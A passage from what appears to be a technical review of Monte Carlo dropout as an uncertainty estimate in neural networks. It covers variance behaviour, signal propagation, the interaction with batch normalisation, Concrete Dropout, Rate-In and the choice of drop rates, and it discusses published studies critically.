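| One unit contributes 1 | 0.111 | 0.33 |
| 10 units contribute 0.1 each | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| 100 units contribute 0.01 each | 0.0011 | 0.03 |
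| One unit contributes 10, another −9 | 20.1 | 4.5 |

The variances of the first and third networks differ by a factor of 100, although their predictions and amounts of training data are the same. The fourth network's variance is very large because its prediction is a small difference between two large numbers, so dropping either one changes the prediction drastically. The formula measures how concentrated the computation is and does not include the number of training examples.

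Replacing a unit with two identical copies, each with half the original output weight, doesn't change the function the network computes with dropout off. But it halves the variance that comes from masking that unit. If the unit contributed c to the output, the variance was proportional to c², and the two independently masked copies give (c/2)² + (c/2)² = c²/2. An exact posterior predictive variance would be the same for both networks unless the prior treated them differently.

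The variance depends on the input through the size of the contributions that the masks remove. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every activation and quadruples the variance, so a dim photograph gets a smaller variance than a brighter copy of it. This probably explains some of the growth in uncertainty when Gal and Ghahramani's ReLU network extrapolated the carbon dioxide measurements. Far from the data the activations are large, so the masks remove large contributions. But an unfamiliar input that produces small activations gets a small variance.

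### False signals

Dropping a unit in a nonlinear network can create a signal as well as weaken one. The unit from the earlier example computes ReLU(a − b) from the values a and b of two other units, so it detects whether a exceeds b. If both are 1, it outputs 0 with dropout off.

At a drop rate of 0.1, the detector outputs 1.11 in the 9 percent of passes in which only a survives, and 0 in all the others. Its output has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.111 − 0.01 = 0.101. The correct output is 0, but the variance is almost as large as that of a prediction of 1 carried by one unit.

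Spreading the comparison over more units reduces the problem. If a and b are each the sum of 100 equal contributions, their difference is approximately normal with a standard deviation of 0.047. The detector's mean output is then about 0.019 and its variance about 0.0008.

Image networks make such comparisons constantly, because they find edges by subtracting neighbouring values. The Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, multiplies the left column of a three-by-three patch by −1, −2 and −1 and the right column by 1, 2 and 1, then adds the results. Without dropout, its output on a patch of ones is 0. The squared contributions add up to 12, so at a drop rate of 0.1 the output has a variance of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 1.15. A real edge, with zeros on the left and ones on the right, gives 4. Random masks therefore produce false edges in featureless areas, and these are typically more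 than a quarter as strong as a real edge.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Monte-Carlo Frequency Dropout* shows this effect in the feature maps of a network that outlines organs in medical scans. A feature map is the grid of values that one convolutional filter produces, with one value for each image position. Dropout at a rate of 0.1 created new edges, broke up existing ones and added variability to uniform regions. The study added dropout to a network pretrained by others to find the liver and its tumours in CT scans, and averaged 30 passes. The overlap between the predicted and true outlines changed by 0.3 percent for the liver and fell by 12 percent for the tumours. The study does not trace the cause, but a tumour covers far fewer positions than the liver around it, so fewer units carry the evidence for it.

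### Compounding across layers

Damage accumulates when a signal passes through several masked layers. Suppose a chain has 12 layers of one unit each, and every unit copies the one before it. At a drop rate of 0.1, the signal reaches the end only if all 12 units are kept, which happens in 0.9¹² = 28 percent of passes. In those passes, scaling by 1/0.9 at each layer multiplies the signal by (1/0.9)¹² = 3.54. The mean is still correct, but the variance is 3.54 − 1 = 2.54 times the squared signal, compared with 0.11 for a single layer.

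Suppose instead that layer l has n_l equal units, each of which copies the average of the layer before it. Each layer then multiplies the mean of the squared signal by 1 plus the variance of its masked average, and the variance relative to the squared signal is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[f]}{\mathbb{E}[f]^2} = \prod_{l}\left(1+\frac{p}{(1-p)\,n_l}\right) - 1$$

The table compares five arrangements at a drop rate of 0.1.

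| Arrangement | Variance relative to the squared signal |
|---|---|
| 1 layer with one unit | 0.11 |
| 12 layers with one unit each | 2.54 |
| 12 layers with 100 units each | 0.013 |
| 11 layers with 100 units and one layer with a single unit | 0.125 |
| 12 one-unit layers, each adding 10 percent through a residual connection | 0.011 |

Width reduces the variance because the errors of many independent masks average out, but this works only if every layer is wide. The single narrow layer in the fourth row accounts for nine tenths of the variance. When its unit is dropped, all the units after it lose their input together, and averaging over them cannot remove the error they share.

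The last row shows the effect of a residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output. If each layer adds 10 percent to the signal and the mask hits only the added part, a dropped unit loses that 10 percent and the rest passes through. If the mask is applied after the addition, it interrupts the main path and the variance is 2.54 again. The protection also weakens as each layer adds more, and a layer that supplies most of the signal is nearly as vulnerable as a layer without a residual connection.

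### How far information travels under dropout

Signal propagation theory studies the same accumulation in deep networks with random weights. It assumes layers so wide that sums over units are approximately normally distributed, and tracks two statistics from layer to layer. The first is the variance, over the random weights, of the values for one input. The second is the correlation r between the values for two inputs, which indicates whether the network can still distinguish them.

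*Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) begins with networks without dropout. If the initial weights are small, all inputs converge to the same representation. If they are large, even similar inputs drift apart until they lose all similarity. In both cases r approaches its final value exponentially with depth, and the characteristic number of layers this takes is called the depth scale. On the boundary between the two regimes the depth scale is infinite, so information can cross a network of any depth.

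Dropout eliminates this boundary. If one input goes through the network twice with independent masks, the two sets of values are no longer identical. The masks raise the variance of each by a factor of 1/(1 − p) but leave their covariance unchanged, because the two masks are independent, and the correlation falls below 1. This happens in every layer and for any positive drop rate, so the depth scale is always finite. Schoenholz and colleagues then trained fully connected networks of 10 to 300 layers to classify handwritten digits. Training succeeded up to a depth of about six depth scales. With drop rates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, it failed beyond about 100 layers. (They call ρ the dropout rate, but it is the probability of keeping a unit.)

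Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues (2018), in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks*, extended the earlier paper's theory to ReLU networks. The usual starting weights have a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to a unit, which keeps the size of the signal constant. With dropout, the variance of the signal grows by 1/(1 − p) per layer, the same factor as in the chain of single units. At a drop rate of 0.4, it would exceed the largest number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent after about 170 layers. Multiplying the variance of the starting weights by 1 − p corrects this exactly.

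The correction stabilises the size of the signal but does not restore the lost information. With these weights, the correlation changes from one layer to the next according to

$$r_{l} = (1-p)\left[\frac{r_{l-1}\arcsin(r_{l-1}) + \sqrt{1-r_{l-1}^2}}{\pi} + \frac{r_{l-1}}{2}\right]$$

The formula applies both to two passes of the same input, which start with a correlation of 1, and to passes of two different inputs. The table gives its results at a drop rate of 0.1.

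| Layers | One input, two masks | Two unrelated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.286 |
| 2 | 0.819 | 0.427 |
| 4 | 0.715 | 0.551 |
| 8 | 0.643 | 0.615 |
| 12 | 0.630 | 0.625 |

After 12 layers, two passes of one image are hardly more alike than passes of two unrelated images. The spread over masks at that depth would be much the same for every input, so it could not show which inputs were unfamiliar. Pretorius and colleagues trained ReLU networks on digits and on CIFAR-10 at various dropout rates and depths, and found that held-out loss became poor beyond roughly six depth scales. The depth scale in this example is 2.3 layers, so that limit is about 14 layers. *If dropout limits trainable depth, does critical initialisation still matter?* (2019) notes that networks of ordinary depth also train from a range of starting weights around the corrected value, so the exact correction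 matters less than the limit on depth.

*Dropout Universality* (Fernandez Sarmiento, 2026) showed that at weak dropout the depth scale is proportional to p^(−1/2) for smooth activation functions such as tanh and to p^(−1/3) for functions with a kink, such as ReLU. Cutting the drop rate tenfold therefore lengthens the depth scale of a ReLU network only about 2.2 times, so even small rates still limit depth. The same laws imply that, for propagation, an equal rate in all layers is the worst way to distribute a fixed amount of dropout. Because the damage grows less than proportionally with the rate, doubling the rate in half of the layers and switching dropout off in the others lengthens the effective depth scale by a factor of 1.4 for smooth functions and 1.6 for ReLU. The paper's experiments suggest putting the dropout near the input, though they measure accuracy and loss, not the quality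 of MC dropout's variance.

All these formulas describe fully connected networks with random weights, before any training. The training experiments show only that the formulas predict which networks can be trained at all. Fernandez Sarmiento also measured how training changes the correlations in a 12-layer ReLU network with a drop rate of 0.001. The mean correlation between different CIFAR-10 images in the last hidden layer fell from 0.90 before training to 0.76 afterwards, making the images easier to tell apart. The formula's limit for very deep networks is 0.98. A successfully trained network has evidently kept enough information to do its task, so the table above, which describes an untrained network, does not estimate the variance in a trained one. Fernandez Sarmiento writes that the effect of dropout on propagation through a whole residual network remains to be derived.

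### Dropout and batch normalisation

A related problem does appear in trained networks, and it comes from the averages that batch normalisation layers store during training and use for prediction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift*, explained why adding dropout to such networks often makes them less accurate. During training, dropout raises the variance of the values that reach the normalisation layer, and the layer stores this higher variance. Switching dropout off for prediction lowers the variance, but the layer still divides by the larger standard deviation from training.

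If a value has a mean of a and a variance of v over the training examples, and the normalisation layer comes directly after dropout, the ratio of the two variances is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{off}}}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{on}}} = \frac{v}{\dfrac{a^2+v}{1-p}-a^2}$$

If a feature has a mean of zero, the ratio of its variance with dropout off to its variance with dropout on is 1 − p. If the mean equals the standard deviation, the ratio is 0.82 at a drop rate of 0.1 and 0.33 at 0.5. Li and colleagues call this mismatch variance shift. It passes through later normalisation layers, which add to it, and in a trained image network the gap between stored and actual variance widened with depth.

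Width also helps when a convolution lies between the dropout and the normalisation, because the convolution sums over many masked channels and the ratio moves towards 1 as their number grows. For the ratio to be close to 1, one quantity in its formula must be large. That quantity was 2.9 in an ordinary residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and 52.7 in a much wider one, which explains why designers of wide residual networks had found dropout useful while designers of narrower ones had not. Li and colleagues recommend placing dropout after the last normalisation layer, or using a form of dropout that changes the variance less. *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) had already proposed recomputing the stored variances after training, with dropout turned off.

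In a network trained with dropout, the stored variances match the masked passes, so the shift affects the ordinary prediction with dropout off, not the T stochastic passes of MC dropout. Comparing the two may therefore overstate the benefit of MC dropout, because some of its gain in accuracy comes from avoiding the shift. Hendrycks and Gimpel's correction fixes the ordinary prediction but would introduce a mismatch into the stochastic passes. With post hoc dropout, the stochastic passes are already mismatched, because the stored variances come from training without masks. At a mean of zero and a drop rate of 0.1, the normalised values have a variance of 1.11 instead of 1, so the layers after them receive larger inputs than in training.

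### Too much variance and too little

Several studies report that MC dropout gives too much variance, and others that it gives too little. Grogan, Dutta and colleagues (2024) found too much in *Quantifying Model Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures*. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 20 units, to reproduce a known formula from fluid dynamics using 80,000 noiseless examples. The standard deviation over 150 passes was well above both the error of the predictions and the standard deviations from a deep ensemble and from variational inference with normal distributions. They called MC dropout underconfident and warned that this might lead engineers to discard accurate predictions.

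The network had so many exact examples of a function of two variables that little uncertainty remained, so the masks must have produced most of the spread. Grogan and colleagues give the drop rate as 0.1 percent. If that figure is right, about 96 percent of the passes kept every hidden unit, and the spread came from about six passes in which one was missing. Grogan and colleagues expected less variance in networks with many more parameters, which agrees with the formula for spread-out contributions.

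Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020), in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, argue the opposite, that the passes agree too much and strongly underestimate the variance. They give two reasons. First, random masks overlap heavily. At a drop rate of 0.1, two masks share 81 percent of all units, or 82 percent of the units that at least one of them keeps. Second, each training step uses a new mask, so every unit must learn to work with every combination of the others, which makes predictions uniform across masks. The networks of a deep ensemble are trained separately and don't have this constraint. Durasov and colleagues' method uses a small fixed set of masks to control the overlap. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also says that masks can represent only a crude set of distributions, which often leads to underestimating epistemic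 uncertainty.

Both reports can be right, because the variance depends on how the network distributes its computation, which differs between networks and between parts of one network. In the feature maps of an image network, neighbouring positions usually hold similar values. If the nine positions in a three-by-three patch each contribute one ninth of a signal of 1, masking them independently at a rate of 0.1 gives a variance of 0.012. The chance that all nine are masked in the same pass is one in a billion. The passes therefore almost never include a prediction made without the feature in that patch, and their predictions are similar whether or not the feature is reliable. If one mask entry covered the whole patch, the variance would be nine times larger.

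Random masks add too much noise to a narrow layer. At a drop rate p of 10 percent, a bottleneck of eight units loses at least one of them in 57 percent of passes. Even when all units contribute equally, the variance of a signal read from a layer of n units is at least p/((1 − p)n) times the squared signal. For eight units, this gives a standard deviation of at least 12 percent of the signal, even with a million training examples. For 1,024 units, the minimum is 1 percent.

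Feature maps can have both problems at once. A missing value barely changes the output of a filter that averages over a patch, but a filter that subtracts neighbours responds to it as if it were an edge. The masks therefore leave the broad content of the image almost untouched and add false fine detail.

MC dropout can also overestimate uncertainty at some inputs and underestimate it at others. In the experiment by Foong and colleagues with two clusters of data, it was somewhat too uncertain at the clusters and about ten times too confident between them. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) describes two defects in MC dropout. The sampled functions tend to be correlated, and each varies more because the masked network has fewer parameters.

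### What training with dropout changes

Defenders of MC dropout can reply that the examples with a single critical unit are unrealistic, because training with dropout discourages such networks. As in the one-layer network that estimated a constant, the average squared error over masks is the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance over masks, so training penalises the variance directly. The penalty is smallest when units that carry the same information contribute equally. For a total contribution of 1 at a drop rate of 0.1, it falls from 0.111 with one unit to 0.0011 with 100. Training also encourages earlier layers to produce such duplicate units, which is the redundancy Srivastava and colleagues wanted when they introduced dropout.

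A wide network trained with dropout at a moderate rate usually keeps its accuracy under random masks because it can duplicate the features it needs across units. But a network with few units has no room for duplicates, and if the mask covers the inputs, the network cannot duplicate an input variable that appears only once in the data.

Training with dropout may also cause the underestimation that Durasov and colleagues describe. The penalty applies only to the training examples, and it lowers the variance there however few there are. An unfamiliar input may activate an unusual combination of units, whose contributions are concentrated or only just cancel, and then the variance rises. This is the best available reason to expect MC dropout to detect unfamiliar inputs, but the rise is a side effect and is not guaranteed, since an unfamiliar input may just as well activate units that contribute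 evenly.

Post hoc dropout has no such training behind it, so the contributions may be as concentrated as the original training happened to leave them. Ledda, Fumera and Roli (2023), in *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the two approaches for regression. They argue that without training on masks the prediction error rises quickly with the drop rate, which leaves only a tiny range of acceptable rates. At the low end of that range, the variance is far smaller than the actual squared errors. Their solution is to use a low rate and multiply the variances by a constant,

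$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{(y_n-\hat{y}_n)^2}{\hat{\sigma}_n^2}$$

where ŷ_n is the mean prediction, σ̂_n² the variance over masks and N the number of held-out examples. If the squared errors are typically 100 times the variances, C is about 100. On eight tabular datasets and five collections of crowd photographs, in which the network had to count people, they found that post hoc dropout with this scaling was competitive with dropout used in training.

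Low rates also make it clearer what post hoc dropout measures. When p is small, almost every pass removes no unit or just one, and the variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}[f] \approx p\sum_j \Delta_j^2$$

where Δ_j is the change in the output when unit j alone is missing. The scaling constant cancels the factor p, and what remains is the sensitivity of the prediction to the loss of single units. This may well be related to error, since a prediction that rests on a few units has less evidence behind it. But it is a property of one fitted network, and it contains no information about other networks that would fit the data equally well.

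Mi and colleagues defend sensitivity as a substitute for uncertainty on different grounds. Let Z be the prediction under a random mask, Y the true value, and C the distance between Y and the mean of Z (a different quantity from the scaling constant above). They prove that for any margin t larger than C,

$$P\big(|Z-Y|\ge t\big) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}[Z]}{(t-C)^2}$$

Suppose the variance is 0.01 and the margin is 0.5. If C, the error of the mean prediction, is 0.1, a masked prediction misses the true value by 0.5 or more at most 6.25 percent of the time. If C is 0.4, the bound is 100 percent, which is uninformative. The masks must therefore be tolerable, because masks that shift the mean prediction away from the truth make the bound useless. The user also does not know C and cannot infer it from the variance, since a network that makes nearly the same wrong prediction under every mask has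 a tiny variance and a large C.

In practice, Mi and colleagues drop C and use only the variance. They added dropout after training to networks that sharpen photographs or estimate the distance to each point in a scene, and it did as well as dropout used during training, or better. Masks that a network was not trained with are therefore not always harmful, but the result depended on where the masks were placed. In the sharpening network, the variance correlated well with the error when dropout was in either of two intermediate layers, where the masks had hardly increased the error.

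## Choosing which layers to drop and at what rate

In MC dropout, the choice of which layers to mask and the dropout rate can each change the predictive variance severalfold. These choices also affect what the variance means, because a rate tuned until the intervals fit held-out data may no longer describe an approximate posterior.

### Placement

Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla made an early comparison of dropout placements in *Bayesian SegNet* (2015), which applied MC dropout to a network that labels every pixel of a photograph. The network's encoder shrinks the image in stages to a small grid of abstract features, and its decoder enlarges the grid again. The comparison covered dropout after every stage, in only the encoder or only the decoder, in only the deepest stages of both, and just before the final classifier. Dropout after every stage regularised the network too strongly, so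 it fitted even its training data less well. Dropout in only the deepest stages worked best. Kendall and his colleagues suggested that early features such as edges are much the same in all plausible networks, so their weights do not need a distribution, while the weights for deeper features such as shape and context do.

That network was trained with the same masks it used for prediction, so the variational interpretation still holds for the masked layers, and the other layers are point estimates. Dropout placements tested only after training lack this justification. Mi and colleagues instead judge them by whether the network can tolerate the masks, and they attribute their good results in intermediate layers to redundancy among the units there.

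Variance can track error less well when the only masks come just before the last layer, as in Mi and colleagues' depth-estimation network. The network was trained with a single dropout layer in that position, and they ran MC dropout there without changing the network. With eight passes, the correlation between the variance and the absolute error was 0.13 across pixels and 0.47 across images, and they describe the variance map as highly localised. Post hoc dropout in intermediate layers raised the correlations to 0.28 and 0.68.

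Late masks change only how the network maps its final features to an output, so if the earlier layers turn an unfamiliar scene into the same features as a familiar one, both scenes get the same variance. However, Mi and colleagues' comparison somewhat overstates the difference between post hoc dropout and the existing dropout layer. They report each method at its best setting, and they could choose between two locations and a range of rates for post hoc dropout, while the existing layer's location was fixed. They expected a network retrained with dropout in its intermediate layers to do about as well as post hoc dropout.

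The most sensitive layers differ between networks. Zeevi and colleagues measured how much information about the input each layer loses to random masks. In a U-Net, an encoder-decoder network for medical images, the decoder layers lost about 40 percent as the drop rate rose from 0.05 to 0.20, while the encoder layers changed little. They suggest that the uniform dark background of the scans protects the early layers and that the decoder has fewer later layers to compensate for the noise. In three classifiers of everyday photographs, however, the early layers were vulnerable and lost half of their information at rates between 0.05 and 0.15. Advice such as "mask the middle" is therefore only a starting point and should be tested on each network.

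### Dropout in networks trained without it

Ledda and colleagues multiply the variance from post hoc dropout by a constant fitted on held-out errors. This preserves the ranking of inputs by variance that the masks produce, but the result is no longer the variance of the outputs under q, because the held-out errors determine its scale.

Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence is Not Reliability*, tested post hoc dropout on brain scans without such a rescaling step. They compared a pretrained tumour-outlining network, to which they added dropout only for prediction, with one they trained themselves with dropout. Both networks dropped whole channels at a rate of 0.2 and made 20 passes for each of 126 patients. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the predicted and true regions coincide and 0 when they do not overlap.

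They measured uncertainty by the predictive entropy of each voxel, a small cube of the scan, and evaluated it with two metrics. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen misclassified voxel has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correctly classified one. The expected calibration error (ECE) groups voxels by predicted probability and averages the gap between that probability and the observed frequency.

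| Measure | Dropout added after training | Trained with dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Dice, whole tumour | 0.853 | 0.885 |
| Dice, enhancing tumour | 0.918 | 0.714 |
| AUROC of entropy against error | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| ECE, whole tumour | 0.232 | 0.091 |
| ECE, enhancing tumour | 0.170 | 0.915 |
| Mean entropy, enhancing tumour | 0.336 | 0.054 |

The masks changed average Dice scores by less than 0.01 in both networks, so they were tolerable. The pretrained network's entropy also helped sort patients by segmentation quality. The quarter of patients with the highest entropy had a median whole-tumour Dice score of 0.835, compared with 0.925 for the quarter with the lowest.

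The severe failure occurred in the network trained with dropout, the one that meets the theory's conditions. Its entropy for the enhancing tumour, the part that absorbs contrast agent and that doctors use to judge treatment, stayed near zero even in patients whose tumour outlines were badly wrong. The AUROC did not reveal this because most voxels are background that is simple to classify, and it is easy to rank a few errors above them.

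However, the calibration error of 0.915 is hard to reconcile with the Dice score of 0.714. If an outline contains the voxels whose average probability exceeds 0.5, the probability of each correctly outlined voxel is within 0.5 of its true label. An error of 0.915 is then possible only if fewer than a fifth of the voxels are correct, which would mean a Dice score below 0.3. The calibration figure is therefore probably wrong. The low entropy still points to overconfidence, unless the same mistake affects it.

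The study can't show that post hoc dropout is safer than dropout in training, because the two networks also differ in architecture, training and accuracy. The pretrained network's publishers reported a Dice score of only 0.79 for the enhancing tumour on their own validation data, so the network may have seen some of the test patients during training. The pretrained network was also underconfident in all regions. Averaging over masks tends to cause underconfidence, but Wong and colleagues don't report the network's calibration error with dropout off.

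### How Concrete Dropout learns a rate for each layer

Searching for a separate rate in each of 20 layers by trial and error would take far too many training runs. Concrete Dropout learns the rates by gradient descent instead. The obstacle is that a mask entry jumps between 0 and 1, so a small change in the drop rate p usually leaves the sampled mask unchanged and gives no gradient. The method replaces the jump with a steep but smooth curve. For each unit, the program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

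$$d = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{u}{1-u}+\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]\right), \qquad \tilde h = \frac{1-d}{1-p}\,h$$

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and d is close to 1 if the unit drops out and close to 0 if it stays. The temperature β sets the steepness. At a drop rate of 0.1 and a temperature of 0.1, u = 0.5 gives a d of almost exactly 0 and u = 0.95 gives 0.999. Only about 5 percent of draws give a value between 0.05 and 0.95. For a given u, d changes smoothly with p, so gradient descent can adjust p.

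As in Gal's analysis of linear regression, the squared error pushes each rate towards zero and the entropy term H pushes it towards 0.5. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, trained their networks with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\|y_n-\hat y_n\|^2 + \eta\sum_l\big[p_l\log p_l+(1-p_l)\log(1-p_l)\big]$$

where p_l is the rate of layer l and η sets the strength of the entropy term.

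A linear output that reads one masked layer shows where the rate settles. Let S be the sum of the squared contributions of the layer's units, averaged over the training examples. The masks add a variance of S p/(1 − p) to the squared error. With the weights held fixed, the best rate satisfies

$$\log\frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{S}{\eta\,(1-p)^2}$$

With η = 0.0001, the value Tangsali and colleagues used, the best rate is 0.18 if S is 0.0001, 0.04 if S is 0.0003, and 0.00005 if S is 0.001. A layer whose output depends on a few large contributions gets almost no dropout, and a layer with many small, redundant ones gets a lot. The method thus avoids the damage that a uniform rate does to narrow layers. The learned rate measures how well the network tolerates losing units from that layer, not how uncertain the layer's weights are.

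Whether the rates still belong to an approximate posterior depends on η. For this loss, the ELBO gives a coefficient of 2n_l/(τN) for a layer with n_l masked units, where τ is the noise precision. It also makes each layer's weight decay proportional to 1 − p_l. Under that objective, the rate is a parameter of q, apart from a small error introduced by the temperature, and it falls as data accumulate. It can fall much too fast, as the earlier single-weight example showed.

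Tangsali and colleagues weighted the entropy term by one fixed η for all layers. Duplicating every training example would therefore leave the optimal dropout rates unchanged, so the entropy term acts as a tuned regularizer that keeps the rates away from zero. The variational interpretation only motivates the loss.

### Learned rates in engineering surrogates

Two studies from 2026 compare Concrete Dropout with deep ensembles in surrogates, networks that predict the result of an engineering simulation in a fraction of its running time. Both studies use simulations without random noise, so the methods only have to estimate the surrogate's own error.

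Chavare (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, trained a network with 25 Concrete Dropout layers on 85 simulations to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms in a crash as the thickness of its two parts varies. All the dropout rates started at 0.10. They rose to between 0.12 and 0.14 in the layers that feed the beam's geometry into the computation and fell to between 0.08 and 0.09 in the others.

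The comparison used five further simulations and the movement of one point on the beam at 101 time steps. A band of two standard deviations either side of the mean contained the true position at every time step with dropout, and at 42 percent of them with an ensemble of ten networks. The dropout band was wider, averaging 13.8 millimetres compared with the ensemble's 7.7. The ensemble predicted more accurately, with a relative error of 2.9 percent compared with 4.5 percent for dropout. Nine of its ten networks agreed closely and were wrong in the same way, and disagreement between networks cannot reveal an error they share.

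Chavare concludes that dropout gives better-calibrated uncertainty with a tenth as many training runs. The evidence is weak because there were only five simulations, and the time steps within each are strongly correlated. The coverage of 100 percent also exceeds the target of about 95 percent.

Tangsali and colleagues had more test data and found the opposite order. They predicted air pressure and friction on the surfaces of cars. They trained on 3,252 fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, and tested on 100 new fastbacks and 100 estate cars, a body style not in the training data. The dropout network's rates started at 0.05, and it made 20 passes. The ensemble had five members. For the rescaled figures, they multiplied the standard deviations by constants fitted separately for each predicted variable on 100 other fastbacks. Each constant is the square root of the one that Ledda and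 colleagues use.

| Measure | Concrete Dropout | Deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 95 percent intervals, fastbacks | 51% | 68% |
| The same after rescaling | 95% | 95% |
| Coverage after rescaling, estates | 93% | 95% |
| Rank correlation of uncertainty and error, fastbacks | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| AUROC for telling estates from fastbacks | 0.65 | 0.88 |

Learning the rates did not give the variance the right size. The fitted multipliers for dropout ranged from 3.6 to 5.0. On a dataset of airflow around wing profiles, the raw dropout intervals were nearly right, with errors 1.2 times as large as the standard deviations implied, compared with 4.3 times on the cars. The settings may partly explain the difference, since Chavare's entropy term was ten times as strong and the rates started twice as high. The two studies used different losses, however, so the coefficients are not strictly comparable.

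Rescaling also could not make the variance respond to unfamiliar inputs. The dropout network's pressure error rose by 18 percent from fastbacks to estates, and its standard deviation rose by 3 percent. The ensemble's error rose by 35 percent and its standard deviation by 11 percent. In a crash dataset, the dropout network's error on the two hardest of seven test simulations was 1.8 times its error on the others, yet its standard deviation was lower on those two, both before and after rescaling.

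The dropout rates did not always settle during training. Tangsali and colleagues trained the crash network for 200 epochs but kept the version from epoch 30, which had the lowest validation error. Some rates approached 0.5 early, but others continued to change after epoch 30, so the reported variance depends on which version they keep. They also warn that the rates do not measure each layer's uncertainty. Chavare, by contrast, takes the high rates of the geometry layers to mean that those layers carry the greatest uncertainty. In discussing the results, Chavare also gives a more modest reading, that the rates reflect how much redundancy the network could accommodate, and the formula for the best rate supports it.

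### Rate-In: a new rate for every input

Concrete Dropout fixes its dropout rates when training ends. Rate-In (Zeevi and colleagues) sets them at prediction time, separately for each layer and input, without labels. It treats a masked layer as a noisy channel and controls how much information the noise destroys.

The measure is again mutual information, this time between a layer's output and the values that it comes from. Zeevi and colleagues define the loss in two slightly different ways. In the version that describes their experiments, I_full is the mutual information between the network's input and the layer's output without dropout, I_drop is the same quantity with dropout, and the loss is the relative drop:

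$$\Delta I = \frac{I_{\text{full}}-I_{\text{drop}}}{I_{\text{full}}}$$

The user chooses a threshold ε for this loss. For one input, the algorithm starts at the first layer with an initial rate and then proceeds as follows:

1. Apply a random mask to the layer's output at the current rate.
2. Estimate the mutual information with and without the mask, using histograms whose bins adapt to the data.
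3. Lower the rate if the loss exceeds ε, and raise it otherwise.
4. Repeat until the loss is within 0.01 of ε, or for at most 30 rounds, and then move to the next layer.

If the mutual information is 2.0 without a mask and 1.7 with one, the loss is 15 percent. With a threshold of 10 percent, the algorithm would then lower the rate. Each layer receives the masked output of the layers before it, so its rate accounts for the effect of their masks. Once all the rates are set, the network makes 30 ordinary MC dropout passes with them.

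Zeevi and colleagues added dropout to published networks after training and compared Rate-In with constant dropout, setting the threshold ε and the rate p to the same value. On microscope images of kidney cells, the network's accuracy was 68 percent without dropout. At a value of 0.05, accuracy was still 68 percent with Rate-In but fell to 53 percent with constant dropout. At 0.20, it was 48 percent with Rate-In and 9 percent with constant dropout. Accuracy was more robust on blood cells. At 0.05, it was 96 percent with Rate-In and 95 percent with constant dropout, and at 0.20 it was 82 and 58 percent.

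Setting ε and p to the same value does not produce the same amount of dropout, though. A threshold of 0.20 allows a fifth of the information to be lost, which in a sensitive layer may correspond to a much lower drop rate. Constant dropout at that lower rate would also preserve accuracy. It is fairer to compare the methods at the best setting tried for each, which is possible for the networks that outline organs. The table gives their expected calibration errors, multiplied by 1,000, for ε and p values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10.

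| Region | Rate-In at 0.10 | Constant at 0.10 | Rate-In, best of three | Constant, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, peripheral zone | 4.58 | 7.85 | 4.26 | 4.40 |
| Prostate, transitional zone | 4.86 | 10.73 | 3.97 | 4.25 |
| Liver | 4.65 | 4.90 | 4.65 | 4.90 |
| Liver tumour | 1.88 | 1.90 | 1.78 | 1.80 |

At a setting of 0.10, Rate-In cuts the calibration error in the transitional zone of the prostate by more than half. With each method at its best setting, the reduction is 7 percent there and 1 to 5 percent in the other regions. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from protecting the user against a bad rate, which is useful when there is no labelled data to tune the rate, but is a smaller achievement than improving the uncertainty estimate.

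In tests on artificial data, Zeevi and colleagues divided the width of the 95 percent intervals by their actual coverage and preferred low values. This measure can favor overconfident intervals. Intervals of width 1 that cover 95 percent of the targets score 1.05, while intervals of width 0.5 that cover only 60 percent score 0.83.

The method takes extra time before the first prediction. On a desktop graphics card, setting the rates took 0.4 to 0.7 seconds for a small image and an average of 10 to 36 seconds for a three-dimensional scan, with a maximum of 96 seconds. Zeevi and colleagues suggest setting the rates once on a validation set and reusing them, but then the rates no longer adapt to each input.

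The search also failed in some deeper layers, because earlier layers had already lost more information than ε allowed and even a dropout rate of zero could not restore it. The result depends on how information is measured, too. When Zeevi and colleagues replaced mutual information with an index of visual similarity, the calibration error at 0.10 fell from 1.88 to 1.74 for liver tumours but rose from 4.86 to 6.72 for the prostate's transitional zone.

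Rate-In has no Bayesian interpretation as it stands. A posterior over the weights depends on the training data and is the same for every new input, but Rate-In gives each input its own distribution of masks, so its predictions don't come from a single q. Their spread measures how sensitive the output is to a controlled loss of information, and ε sets how much loss is allowed.

### Regions of good settings

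A single best rate is of little use if a slightly different one gives much worse intervals. Amouzou and Lee (2026), in *A Cubing Strategy for Identifying Stable Hyperparameter Regions for Uncertainty Quantification*, looked for regions of settings that work. Their networks predict a quantity at unmeasured locations. They varied the drop rate from 0.1 to 0.9, the weight decay from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹, and the interval half-width k from 1 to 10 standard deviations. Each pair of drop rate and weight decay requires training a new network, but changing k does not.

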